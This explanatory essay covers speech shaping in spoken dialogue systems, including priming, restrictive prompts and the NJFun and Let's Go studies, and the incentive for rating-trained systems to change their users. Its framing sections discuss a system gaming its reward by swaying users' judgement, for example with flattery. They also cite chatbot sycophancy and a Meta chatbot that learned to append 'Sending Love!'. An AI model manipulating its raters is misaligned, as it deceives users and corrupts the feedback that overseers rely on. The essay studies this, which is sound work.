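# Changing the User to Improve the Metric: Speech Shaping in Dialogue Systems and the Incentive for AI to Manipulate

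## The user as conversation partner and judge

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that carries out a task, such as giving bus times or booking a flight, by talking with a person. Its speech recogniser, which turns the user's speech into text, makes mistakes. Engineers can respond by building a better recogniser or by getting users to speak in a form that the existing one handles well. The prompt "What city are you leaving from?" gets shorter and more predictable answers than "How can I help you?" Speech shaping is any deliberate design that steers users' speech in this way.

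Designers publish speech-shaping techniques openly and the field accepts them, even though they improve a system's results by changing its users. This matters more when the system learns from a score, and even more when users provide that score by rating the conversation. Such a system could in principle raise its ratings by changing the people who give them, and some of those changes would be manipulation. AI safety researchers study the same problem in chatbots trained on human approval.

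### One telephone call

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, an experimental telephone service from AT&T Labs that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. The paper's sample call begins with an open question, "How may I help you?" The caller replies, "I'd like to find um winetasting in Lambertville in the morning." The speech recogniser transcribes this as "I'd like to find out wineries the in the Lambertville in the morning." It also produces a confidence score, which estimates how reliable the match is.

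A language-understanding component then picks out the items the task requires, which are usually called slots (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*). A flight-booking system has slots for the two cities and the date. NJFun has slots for the type of activity, the place and the time of day, and the garbled sentence contains usable values for all three.

Next the dialogue manager, the component that controls the conversation, chooses whether to search the database at once or check its values with the caller first. In this call it accepts the winery without comment, then asks the caller to confirm Lambertville and, after that, the morning. The caller says yes both times. The system queries its database, finds one winery near Lambertville that is open in the morning, and composes a reply, which a speech synthesiser reads out. Before saying goodbye, the system asks the caller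 for feedback of "good", "so-so" or "bad", and the caller says "good".

A second call in the same paper is rated "bad". The caller asks for a historic site in Stanhope, but the recogniser's text includes a zoo. The caller rejects the zoo, then picks historic sites from a list of activities. When the system says "Please give me more information", the caller says nothing. By the time the caller says "Stanhope", the system has moved on to the time of day, and the recogniser returns no text. The system ends by offering eleven historic sites from all over New Jersey.

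### Scores and the people who give them

A metric is the number by which people judge a system, and an evaluator is the person or program whose judgement supplies it. For the recogniser alone the standard metric is the word error rate. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, define it by comparing the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and counting the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that separate them:

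word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

In the Lambertville call, the recogniser replaced "um" with "out" and "winetasting" with "wineries", and it inserted "the" twice. Those four errors in eleven spoken words give a word error rate of about 36%. The first answer in the Stanhope call has five errors in twelve words, or about 42%. The two rates are close, yet one caller got the winery and the other got a list of the wrong size. Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so a mistaken "the" counts as much as a mistaken "zoo".

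Designers therefore also measure the whole conversation. Jurafsky and Martin list the task success rate (how often the system booked the right flight or put the right event on the calendar), the share of slots with wrong values, and the length of the dialogue. *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000), an earlier paper on NJFun, adds user satisfaction and, for commercial services, sales figures.

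These metrics need different evaluators. Word error rate requires someone to transcribe the call. To measure task success, a person or program must compare the outcome with what the caller wanted. The NJFun researchers could do this because they had assigned each caller a task, such as finding a museum for a rainy afternoon in Morristown. A public telephone service has no record of what its callers want. The obvious substitute is to ask callers at the end of the call, which takes little effort.

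### State, action, policy, reward

At every step of a call, a dialogue system has to choose whether to confirm or move on, or whether to ask an open or a narrow question. A designer can settle each case by hand or use reinforcement learning, which *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes as learning through trial and error: a program acts on its surroundings, receives positive or negative feedback, and adjusts its actions to collect as much positive feedback as possible.

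The vocabulary is small. The state is a summary of the conversation so far. NJFun's state has seven features, among them which slot the system is working on, how confident the recogniser was, how many times the system has asked, and whether earlier parts of the call went badly. An action is whatever the system does next, such as putting a question or querying the database. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next action from the state. The reward is the number that training makes as large as possible. Singh and colleagues write a call as a chain,

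*s*₁ →(*a*₁, *r*₁) *s*₂ →(*a*₂, *r*₂) *s*₃ → …

where the system is in state *s*₁, takes action *a*₁, receives reward *r*₁ and arrives in state *s*₂. In NJFun every reward before the end of the call is zero, so the whole conversation comes down to one number at its close.

Two quantities, both estimated from recorded calls, describe everything the learner has to deal with: *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *R*(*s*, *a*), the average reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. In a telephone service, *P* describes people, whereas in a board game it would describe the board and the opponent, and the rules would fix *R*. For example, *P* includes the probability that the next state contains a town with high confidence if the system asks only for the town. Singh and colleagues make this explicit in their diagram of a dialogue system as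 a learning problem, where the population of users is the environment that the system acts on.

The users appear again at the end of the call. NJFun's final action consists of querying the database, presenting the results and, in the paper's words, "asking the user to provide a reward". If the reward is the caller's rating, then *R* describes people as well. Singh and colleagues converted ratings of "good", "so-so" and "bad" into 1, 0 and −1 for comparison, but they trained the system on task completion, which a program could read from the logs. They still listed user satisfaction as a possible reward, and other designers have used it.

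A user who supplies the reward is both conversation partner and judge. Everything a dialogue system says reaches the person who is about to grade it, so the system can influence the standard it is graded by. A chess program can't do this, because its moves don't change what counts as checkmate.

### Three ways a score can rise

Let *u* stand for what the user says, *f* for what the system makes of it, and *g* for the user's way of turning the result into a rating. The score is then

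*r* = *g*(*f*(*u*))

and it can rise through a change in any of the three letters.

A change in *f* means the system has become better at its task. For example, engineers train the recogniser on more speech or correct the opening hours in the database. The same request from the same caller then gets a better answer, so the higher score is deserved.

A change in *u* means that the user speaks differently and the task becomes easier. In the Stanhope call, for example, after the system had read out its list of activities, the caller dropped the town and the time and said only, "I would like to visit a historic site." The same recogniser that had produced the zoo a moment before made two harmless errors in those eight words. Schatzmann and colleagues report that commercial services often ask for one item at a time because callers then give shorter answers, stray less from the subject and are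 easier to recognise.

Recognition accuracy depends partly on how people speak. According to Jurafsky and Martin, good recognisers from around 2023–4 had error rates of 1.4% on clean recordings of audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, 11% on calls between family members and 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties, though distant microphones explain part of the last figure. The two telephone figures make the fairer comparison, and there the rate nearly doubles when people talk to someone they know well (the strangers also had prompts to talk about, which may have helped). People seem to adjust their speech for machines to some extent without being asked. According to the same chapter, speech addressed to machines tends to be slower, clearer and simpler than speech between humans. But Jurafsky and Martin also note that recognisers do worse when frustrated callers raise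 their voices and stretch their syllables, as in "BAL-TI-MORE".

A gain of this kind is not evidence of a better recogniser. Two services with identical recognisers can have quite different word error rates because one words its questions better. The caller still benefits, though, because someone who says "Lambertville" when asked for a town gets to the winery sooner.

When *g* changes, the user judges the same result differently, and the rating goes up. Suppose that after failing to find the town of Stanhope, NJFun had told callers, before the closing question, that most people were delighted with the service. This looks like manipulation, because some callers might then have said "so-so" instead of "bad" even though NJFun still had not found them a historic site in Stanhope.

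Respectable design work also includes milder influences on users' judgement. Singh and colleagues remark that some users like frequent confirmations, even unnecessary ones, because these give them confidence that the system is understanding them. Schatzmann and colleagues say that one-item-at-a-time dialogue may be less efficient but gives an assuring feeling of progress. In both cases the caller may rate the call more highly for a reason other than how well the task went. It would be harsh to call a superfluous "Did you say you want to go in the morning?" manipulative, but it affects the score in the same way as the remark about delighted customers. This is one reason why deciding what counts as manipulation takes an argument and not just a description of the mechanism.

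A learner that receives only *r* cannot draw that boundary. Training favours whatever actions have led to higher scores, and a system can raise its score by giving a better answer, asking an easier question or making the user a more lenient judge. NJFun's state records the recogniser's confidence and the number of attempts, so a designer could at least see from the call log that recognition had become easier. But none of the state's seven features records the standard by which a caller chooses between "so-so" and "good". This leaves open what would keep a system that is free to change its users' speech, as ordinary design permits, from changing their judgement as well.

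The danger was slight for NJFun because Singh and colleagues wrote all its prompts by hand and included no flattering remarks. The system learned only which prompts to use and whether to confirm.

### Ratings in today's chatbots

A chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, writes its own sentences and learns from ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

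The established method relies instead on paid expert annotators, who follow written guidelines and whose priorities may differ from those of the people who use the product. For this reason, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand receives one, so the researchers first built a reward model, a program that predicts how likely a reply is to earn a heart, and used its predictions as part of the reward. What the model writes can sway paid raters too, but they are judging replies to other people's requests. A user who attaches a heart is judging the reply to their own request, as in the NJFun call.

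Other projects combine these sources of feedback or retrain more quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots whose main reward comes from a model that predicts which replies people prefer. Models that predict how real users will behave contribute less, because the behavioural data are too noisy to be the main source of reward. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, turns users' interactions with its Composer model into reward signals and can release a retrained version about five hours later.

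Users of these systems change what they say, much as telephone callers do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that people rewrite their prompts in response to a model's output and that this improves performance. It represents the user as a set of probabilities for the next prompt given the model's last response, similar to the role of *P* in NJFun. When Han and colleagues gave too much weight to predicted user ratings, in the form of hearts, their chatbot began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

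## How a system's choice of words changes what users say

In the gentlest form of speech shaping, designers change what users say by changing the system's own wording, without giving users any instructions. Someone who hears "Where are you leaving from?" is more likely to say "leaving" in reply than someone who hears "Where do you want to leave from?" Putting a word into the system's speech so that users will adopt it is called lexical priming, and the word is called a prime. The technique depends on entrainment, people's tendency to adopt each other's words, phrasing and manner of speaking in conversation.

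People constantly adopt each other's wording in conversation, which is called entrainment. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reviews dozens of examples. In one experiment, researchers telephoned Dutch shopkeepers to ask when they closed. Shopkeepers who were asked "At what time does your shop close?" tended to say "At five o'clock", while those who were asked "What time does your shop close?" tended to say "Five o'clock". In another, pairs of people who had to tell several pictured shoes apart settled on "pennyloafer" for one of them. They often kept saying "pennyloafer" after the other shoes were gone and "shoe" would have been enough.

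### Why people take up a machine's words

Psychologists have several explanations for entrainment, and they lead to different predictions about machines.

On the automatic account, understanding a word activates its entry in the listener's mental vocabulary. The activation fades slowly, so the word comes to mind more easily when the listener next speaks. This doesn't require the listener to think about the other party, so a person and a telephone system should have the same effect if the listener pays equal attention to both.

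Brennan and Clark, who ran the pennyloafer experiment, see entrainment as a form of agreement. A speaker who calls an object a pennyloafer proposes a way of thinking about it, and the partner accepts by using the same word. Brennan and Clark call this agreement a conceptual pact. It is specific to the two people who made it, so a speaker should be less likely to keep using the word with a new partner.

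The third explanation is that people choose words they expect their listener to understand, and listeners probably understand a word they have just used. If people think machines understand little beyond their own vocabulary, they should copy machines more than they copy other people, and copy the most primitive-looking machines most. Branigan and colleagues also consider politeness, since using a different word can sound like a correction. But nobody has a reason to be more polite to a computer than to a person, so politeness would not lead people to copy computers more.

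Branigan's group isolated the effect of belief with a typed picture-naming game. The partner was always a program following the same script, but some participants thought it was a computer and others thought it was a person. Participants first called an object by its usual name, such as "bench", twice and saw that the partner had picked the right picture. Then the partner called it a "seat". Participants who thought they were playing with a computer switched to the unusual name 67% of the time, compared with 15% for those who thought they were playing with a person.

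In a variant of the game, all participants expected a computer partner, but some saw a start-up screen for a "Basic version" with a 1987 copyright date and others saw one for an "Advanced version: Professional edition". Neither version made errors, but participants copied the "Basic" version's words more. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern across five experiments, in speech as well as in typing.

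Automatic activation can't produce a gap of 52 percentage points between people who read identical words, so belief must matter a good deal. The belief also persisted despite contrary evidence, since most participants stopped using "bench" even though they had twice seen the "computer" understand it.

Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023), in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, tested whether users' copying of an agent's words depends on which words the agent understands. They had 120 students order office supplies through a simulated agent. The agent first asked for an item by a less common name, such as "sofa" instead of "couch", and the student later had to order the same item. A control group that never saw the agent's words used the less common name 21.7% of the time. Among students who had seen them, the figure was 66.5% if the agent understood both names and 76.4%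 if it understood only the less common one. Seeing the agent's word thus raised its use by about 45 percentage points even when students didn't need to copy it, and needing to copy it added about ten more. The rate of copying didn't change noticeably during the experiment.

Ostrand and colleagues conclude that users come to a conversation expecting machines to be limited. They think mere repetition is an unlikely explanation because an average of seven other items came between the agent's word and the student's, and because repetition alone would have produced the same figure in every group. This rules out repetition as the only cause, but how much of the 45 points repetition explains is still unknown. Every student knew the partner was an agent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their expectations from the effect of having just read the word.

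The best evidence for the automatic account comes from *Lexical alignment in triadic communication* (Foltz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2015), in which 40 pairs of German students played a picture-matching game. One player told the other where to put each picture, after a recorded voice over headphones had announced which picture came next. Sometimes the recording used a different name from the one the partner had used earlier, for example "pitcher" instead of "jug". Speakers overwhelmingly repeated the recording's word, even though only the partner had to understand the instruction. They kept to the partner's word more often when the pictures were abstract shapes, which the partner could easily have failed to recognise under a new name, so consideration for the listener does seem to play a part, mostly when a misunderstanding is likely. Foltz and colleagues also allow that speakers may have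 been deliberately adopting the recording's words.

An agreement between conversation partners about what to call something has measurable effects. Foltz and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which a partner who had been saying "the shiny cylinder" switched to "the silver pipe". Listeners took longer to look at the object than when a newcomer called it "the silver pipe", as if the first partner had broken an agreement. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) looks for such agreements by comparing real pairs with artificial pairs of speakers who never talked to each other. Humans shared wording because of their history together, while agents built on language models did so because of similar training and long descriptions. A language model may therefore match its partner's words without the two having agreed on them.

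These explanations are compatible, and most researchers accept some mixture of them. The proportions matter in practice because copying that rests on a low opinion of machines should decline as machines improve, while copying that comes from activation should continue even with very capable machines and may outlast the conversation.

### Four wordings on a Pittsburgh bus line

People in laboratory studies know they are in an experiment and don't need the information they ask for. Stoyanchev and Stent (2009) ran what was, as far as they knew, the first test on the public, reported in *Lexical and Syntactic Priming and Their Impact in Deployed Spoken Dialog Systems*. They used Let's Go, a Carnegie Mellon University telephone service that gave bus times for Pittsburgh. Let's Go asked callers where they were leaving from and going to, and confirmed each place. Callers could answer with a single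 word or a whole sentence.

For two months the researchers ran the service with four sets of prompts and changed nothing else. They then analysed 2,184 calls. The table shows how often callers chose "leaving" over "leave" and "going" over "go", and how often the recogniser found a place name in the answer.

| Prompts | "Leaving" rather than "leave" | "Going" rather than "go" | Departure place found | Arrival place found |
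|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where are you leaving from?", confirmed with "Leaving from X" | 74.5% | 84.4% | 63.8% | 72.2% |
| The same question, confirmed with "From X" | not analysed | not analysed | 61.0% | 77.4% |
| "What is the place of your departure?", confirmed with "X" | 61.3% | 66.6% | 61.5% | 74.5% |
| "Where do you want to leave from?", confirmed with "You want to leave from X" | 43% | 46.5% | 66.0% | 82.0% |

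The third row gives the callers' own preference, because those prompts contain none of the four verb forms. Callers who heard "leaving" used it 13 points more often than that, and callers who heard "leave" used "leaving" 18 points less often. The other verb shows the same pattern. The samples are small, however, with 128 utterances for "leave" and 109 for "go". Stoyanchev and Stent also counted words in the recogniser's output instead of in human transcripts, so some of the verbs may be recognition errors.

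The last column matters most to a designer. The arrival question in the bottom row, "Where do you want to go to?", produced a recognisable place ten percentage points more often than "Where are you going to?" in the top row. That difference and the one between the bottom and third rows are statistically significant, but none of the differences for departure places are. A weakness of the measure is that it counts an answer even if the recogniser found the wrong place.

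Stoyanchev and Stent conclude from the result that designers can word prompts to guide callers towards speech that the system handles well. But the verbs probably had little to do with the ten-point difference. In their data, only about 2% of answers to the place questions contained one of the four verb forms, far too few to explain the difference. The wording of the question must have changed something else about the answers, perhaps their length or timing. A designer who only wants the higher figure can use the better prompt without knowing why it works.

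### A planted error

*Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog* (Stoyanchev and Stent, 2009), a follow-up that used human transcripts, examined whether callers would change how they gave a time. A caller can say "ten thirty", "ten thirty p.m." or "ten thirty in the evening". The bare form is common but ambiguous, and the form with "a.m." or "p.m." is the shortest unambiguous one.

The researchers simulated a recognition error to give callers a reason to repeat the time. Let's Go always asked callers to confirm a different but similar-sounding time, phrased in the form under test. The callers were members of the public who needed a bus, and the simulated error added at least one exchange to their calls. The researchers collected about 2,000 calls and transcribed 50 for each form.

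Callers in the "a.m./p.m." group used that form for 25% of the times they gave before the planted error. This rose to 49% in the first utterance with a time after the error and 63% over the rest of the call. Among callers who heard the bare form, use of "a.m." and "p.m." fell from 30% to 21%. Callers who heard "in the evening" or the like used such phrases 4% of the time both before and after the error. Stoyanchev and Stent suspect that callers found the longer phrases inefficient or doubted that the system would recognise them. In that group, use of "a.m." and "p.m." rose from 24% to 37%, so some callers may have inferred that they should specify the half of the day and chosen the shorter way to do it.

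Some callers happened to use the same form as the system, so it looked as though the system had adopted theirs. Of these callers, 81.8% kept the form when they corrected the error. When the system had used a different form, only 37.5% kept their own, and those who changed were slightly more likely to switch to a third form than to the system's. A designer who wants callers to keep using a convenient expression can therefore have the system repeat it back to them.

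### Which words catch on

Parent and Eskenazi (2010), in *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system*, examined a year of transcribed calls and found by regression that callers adapted their vocabulary to the system's. They then changed the system's vocabulary, and the distribution of callers' words changed with it. This before-and-after evidence is stronger than the regression, because callers and systems can share common words without either influencing the other.

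*Nontrivial Lexical Convergence in a Geography-Themed Game* (Bergqvist, Manuvinakurike and colleagues, 2020) notes that Parent and Eskenazi's results suggest callers adopt words from everyday speech more often than rarer words that feel unnatural or hard. This limits the designer's choice of primes, which should ideally come naturally to callers as well as being easy for the recogniser to distinguish.

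### Two weeks with different primes

Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso (2011), in *Towards Choosing Better Primes for Spoken Dialog Systems*, tried to find primes that met both conditions. They ran a dialogue system for one week with one set of primes and for a second week with another, and they didn't tell the users about the change. The results moved in different directions:

| Measure | First set of primes | Second set of primes |
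|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Successful dialogues | 48.5% | 54.8% |
| Acceptable system outputs | 71.1% | 68.3% |

Both main metrics improved with the new primes. The recogniser made about a tenth fewer errors, and more than half of the dialogues now succeeded. But the share of acceptable system outputs fell by almost three points. Someone who read the second system's responses one by one might therefore have called it slightly worse, even though more of its dialogues succeeded.

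Users also felt that the system answered faster with the new primes, but it didn't. In the notation of the previous section, the researchers meant to change *u*, what users say, and *g*, how users judge the result, appears to have changed too, although nobody had added any flattery. Perhaps a conversation with fewer misunderstandings feels quicker, in which case the mistaken impression is a harmless by-product of a better call. It would still raise a satisfaction score even though the system was no faster.

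The comparison is confounded because the callers and their devices changed between the two weeks, and either change could have affected both the word error rate and the impression of speed. The new primes also brought no gain when the researchers tested recognition offline, although a gain would be expected if the new words were easier for the recogniser. It is therefore plausible that changing the primes affected both users' speech and their judgement, but the results don't establish how much of either change the primes caused. Lopes and colleagues later automated the choice of primes, which made the direction of such side effects more important.

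### Whether the change lasts

Bergqvist and colleagues tested, within a single session, whether priming is temporary, with users going back to their old words as soon as the system stops using its own. They had 32 Americans play a ten-minute game in which they described the positions of countries to an agent called Nellie, whom a researcher secretly controlled. Nellie mentioned no directions for the first four countries. For the next four, she asked questions in terms the player had not been using, such as "Is it to the west of Hungary?" for a player who preferred "left" and "above", and then she stopped asking such questions.

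Players whom Nellie primed with compass directions used them for 15% of their location terms before the priming, 53% during it and 65% afterwards. Use of "borders" rose from 0% to 31%, then fell to 26%. Use of "next to" rose from 1% to 28% but fell to 5% once the priming ended, and the increase in words like "left" and "right" was not statistically significant. Bergqvist and colleagues explain the difference with conceptual pacts. In their account, players accepted compass points and borders as an improvement because people normally describe maps that way, and treated the other terms as a temporary quirk of Nellie's. Each group had only six to ten players, so the evidence is only suggestive. The players made no more mistakes with the unfamiliar terms.

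Users' language can change further over months. Levow (2003), in *Learning to Speak to a Spoken Language System*, analysed a field trial of a telephone system for e-mail, calendars, weather and share prices. The 14 new users each made at least ten calls. After their first hundred utterances, they used significantly fewer words and constructions that the system couldn't process, although nobody had explicitly corrected them. Their vocabulary also shrank, from 54 different words per hundred to 35. The system's developers used 50.

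When Levow excluded errors caused by unknown words and constructions, the improvement in recognition was no longer significant, so the gain came mainly from users no longer saying those things. Priming can't be the whole explanation, because any two users shared only about half of their words, which suggests that each settled on whatever had worked for them. Levow thinks the narrower vocabulary also meant that users needed more training to make full use of the system.

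Neither study shows whether people keep using a machine's words when they turn to someone else. *Persistent Lexical Entrainment in HRI*, an experiment on human–robot interaction, found that people kept using a robot's words after the interaction was over, which suggests that they don't copy a machine only so that it will understand them. The effect was weaker than with a human partner, whereas Branigan and colleagues found that people copied computers more. Both results make sense if much of the copying during a conversation with a machine is meant to help the machine understand. That motive disappears when the conversation ends, leaving only the copying that people would also do with each other.

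### Words from chatbots

The enlarged 2026 version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, first posted in 2024) reports a larger experiment using a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 496 participants played twelve rounds of a picture-guessing game. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". After each round, participants described the picture aloud. They used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used the alternative.

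Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures for a future human player, with no chatbot present. The figures were now 58% and 23%. A belief that machines need simple or familiar words does not easily explain this, because the intended listener was a person. When participants had to pick the word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time, where chance would have given 50%, so their stated preferences had moved less than their speech. Only 15 of the 496 participants mentioned the chatbot's choice of words when asked whether they had noticed anything about its language.

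Three minutes is short enough that the participants may have felt they were still playing the same game. To look for lasting effects, the researchers transcribed 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted podcast conversation and searched for words that early versions of ChatGPT used far more than human writers did. They compared each word with a combination of neutral words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than expected from the comparison. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis using various false, earlier release dates, they found no such rise.

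Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a weaker effect in 22.1 million words of science and technology podcasts. Taken together, 20 words associated with chatbots became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no significant change. But only five of the individual increases were significant, and "delve" was not among them. "Realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. "Align" became more common, possibly because podcasters had started talking about aligning AI. Anderson and colleagues don't settle on a cause, since many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT and chatbots may only have amplified the trend. Yakura and colleagues have a much larger sample and a better comparison, and their experiment shows that chatbots can have this effect on individuals. It is unclear how much of the change in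 public speech comes from conversations with chatbots and how much from reading text that chatbots wrote.

Evidence from writing is more abundant but harder to interpret, because a chatbot may have written the text itself. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) traces the uptake of words associated with AI in news writing. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found more of these words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers and in conference talks, where speakers may have read from a script that a chatbot drafted.

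Some of the changes have since reversed. By early 2026, "delve" was 15% less common in science and technology podcasts than the comparison predicted. OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it, and GPT-5 added it less often than human writers did. Yakura and colleagues also think that people began to avoid the word after media coverage made it known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before.

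## How restrictive prompts and error messages change what users say

Users can ignore a prime. A Pittsburgh caller who heard "leaving" and said "leave" could still get a bus time. Designers who want more control can tell users what to say, ask for one item at a time, or reject any input in the wrong form.

Zoltan-Ford (1991), in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, argues that people's requests to computers are usually clear, but that people word the same request in too many ways for a designer to anticipate them all. The designer can instead reduce the variety, either overtly or covertly. Overt restriction means giving users a list of permitted words and phrases. Critics thought this was cumbersome because users would keep thinking of natural synonyms that weren't on the list. Covert restriction uses no list. The designer words the program's messages consistently,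 hoping users will copy them, and can have the program respond to anything else with an error message. Zoltan-Ford uses "shaping" only for the error messages and calls unforced copying "modeling", while speech shaping in the broad sense covers both.

### An inventory program with a secret rule

Zoltan-Ford tested covert restriction on 48 adults from the Baltimore business community, none of whom considered themselves experienced with computers. They thought they were using an inventory program that understood everyday English. They worked through 30 memos from imaginary colleagues, such as a note that all but one of the rust ashtrays had broken. Half typed their requests, and the others spoke into a microphone connected to a box labelled "COMPUVOICE III", which contained only lights and lead weights. A researcher read or listened to every request and entered it into the real program.

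For half of the participants, the program carried out any request, however they worded it. For the other half, it accepted only requests that matched the wording of its own messages. Nobody told the second group about this rule, but an introductory letter told all participants that the program might not always understand them and that they should reword the request when it didn't.

One restricted participant's session began with the question "Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?" When the participant answered "Yes", the program replied "I don't understand" and repeated the question. It did the same when the participant asked how much the company was charging for small waste baskets. The participant then tried "I need to retrieve an item", which worked. Soon afterwards, the program rejected "I wish to input a new item" but accepted "I need to input an item".

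On the first attempt at each task, about 90% of the restricted participants' requests matched the program's wording, compared with about 35% of the other group's. Restricted participants learned quickly. Those who saw terse messages such as "Enter, change or display product?" conformed in an average of 8.2 of the first ten tasks and 9.7 of the next ten. Full sentences were harder to copy. Participants restricted to them made 2.8 times as many false starts, partly because they were used to saying "I would like" where the program required "I want" or "I need".

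The gap between 90% and 35% overstates how much the two groups' language differed. "Please enter product" counted as a failure because of the "please", and 78% of the unrestricted participants' requests contained the program's verb. A program that picked out the verb and ignored the rest would have gained much of the benefit without rejecting those requests.

Restricted participants conformed highly, but the system rejected an average of 10.5 messages from each of them, mostly early in the session. Participants rated computers in general before the session and this system afterwards, and the ratings improved on 12 of 15 scales. But satisfaction rose only among the unrestricted participants, while the restricted ones were slightly satisfied both before and after. A designer would therefore choose the restricted version if they measured only conformity, but not if they measured satisfaction.

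In interviews, restricted participants said they hadn't felt hampered. They reasoned that computers have smaller vocabularies than people, and that one has to learn how to communicate with any partner. This was sensible, but the researcher behind the program could understand the sentences it rejected. Participants may have accepted the limits only because they believed the limits were real. Zoltan-Ford recommends consistent wording, terse messages and friendly error messages that repeat the permitted words, but she concludes that users will be more satisfied if the program can handle more variety.

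### Speech Graffiti

Restriction can work even when users know about it. In *Shaping spoken input in user-initiative systems*, Tomko and Rosenfeld (2004) at Carnegie Mellon University told people to "speak simply" to a simulated system, which then rejected conversational or complex requests. All of the users adapted well enough to complete tasks, and their comments afterwards showed that they had kept the required form in mind.

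The same researchers worked on Speech Graffiti, a small artificial language for many different information services. Users learn it from a short tutorial. They state each item as a name, "is" and a value, as in "theater is Galleria", and then ask "what are the show times?" *Speech Graffiti habitability*, by Tomko and Rosenfeld, reports a study in which 23 people used the language to get information about films, and 82% of their utterances followed its rules.

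Individual scores varied widely around that average, from 41% to 99%. People who followed the rules more than 80% of the time completed an average of 6.9 tasks, and the rest completed 3.5. Those who followed the rules more often were also more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.60. This may be because correct requests got results, or because people who liked the system made more effort to learn its rules. The six participants who preferred another version of the service that accepted ordinary English produced 45% of the utterances that broke the rules.

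In *Shaping User Input in Speech Graffiti*, Tomko and Rosenfeld (2006) tested a more lenient version of the system to help people who struggled. It accepted many everyday requests and repeated them back in the official form, so that users might gradually start using it themselves. In a study of 29 people, 63.8% of utterances to the lenient version followed the rules, compared with 64.6% for the original. That difference wasn't statistically significant, nor were the differences in tasks completed, time per task or satisfaction.

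Tomko and Rosenfeld think users had little reason to change because they could get the information without using the official form. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the original version did reject everyday requests and its users conformed no more often. The original version responded to such requests with a beep, whereas the error messages in Zoltan-Ford's study contained the words users needed. The official form was also much stranger than the primes that worked on bus callers. Switching from "leave" to "leaving" is easy, but people don't normally say "theater is Manor". For the next version, Tomko and Rosenfeld planned explicit corrections beginning "I think you meant".

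### Menus and one question at a time

Most telephone services restrict callers through system initiative, in which the system asks for one item at a time and limits what the user can usefully say, rather than asking them to learn a special language. *Designing prompts*, a guide for developers from the speech-software company Nuance, calls such dialogues "directed". If the system can't recognise an answer, the next prompt can be more explicit: "Please state the name of the city you're leaving from." Kotelly's textbook chapter *Writing Effective Prompts* lists retry, timeout and help prompts among the standard types. Callers may therefore hear explicit instructions only after something has gone wrong.

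Narrow questions shorten callers' answers and let the designer reduce the number of words the recogniser has to tell apart. *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers* (Hone and Baber, 2001) gives the example of the digit 0. Callers may say "oh" or "nought", but a recogniser easily confuses both with other digits, so it performs better if it accepts only "zero".

This works only if callers comply. Hone and Baber describe a study in which a strict word order improved recognition but made overall performance worse, because users kept breaking the rule. A more flexible order gave the best results. They also cite evidence that explicit instructions help. When a service asked "Will you accept this call?", 54.5% of responses were just "yes" or "no", compared with 80.5% when the prompt was "Say 'yes' if you accept that call, otherwise say 'no'".

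Hone and Baber's own experiment compared a spoken menu with an open question. Thirty people used a home-banking system to try four tasks, such as finding a savings balance. Half heard "Say one of the following services; balance, statement, others". The other half heard "Which service do you require?", and the system accepted 27 words and phrases that the researchers had chosen after a small trial. For the statements in the table, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree".

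| Measure | Spoken menu | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed out of four | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| "I always knew what to say to the system" | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| "Overall I think this is a good system" | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| "I would use this system" | 4.4 | 5.1 |

All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. The recogniser performed about equally well in both versions, so the improvement seems to have come from callers knowing what to say, which is a change in *u* rather than *f* in the notation of the first section.

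But the experiment doesn't show that menus are better than a system that understands everyday requests. The open question invited callers to say anything, even though only 27 answers would work. Menus also take time to listen to, and Hone and Baber cite advice to offer no more than four options at once because human memory is limited.

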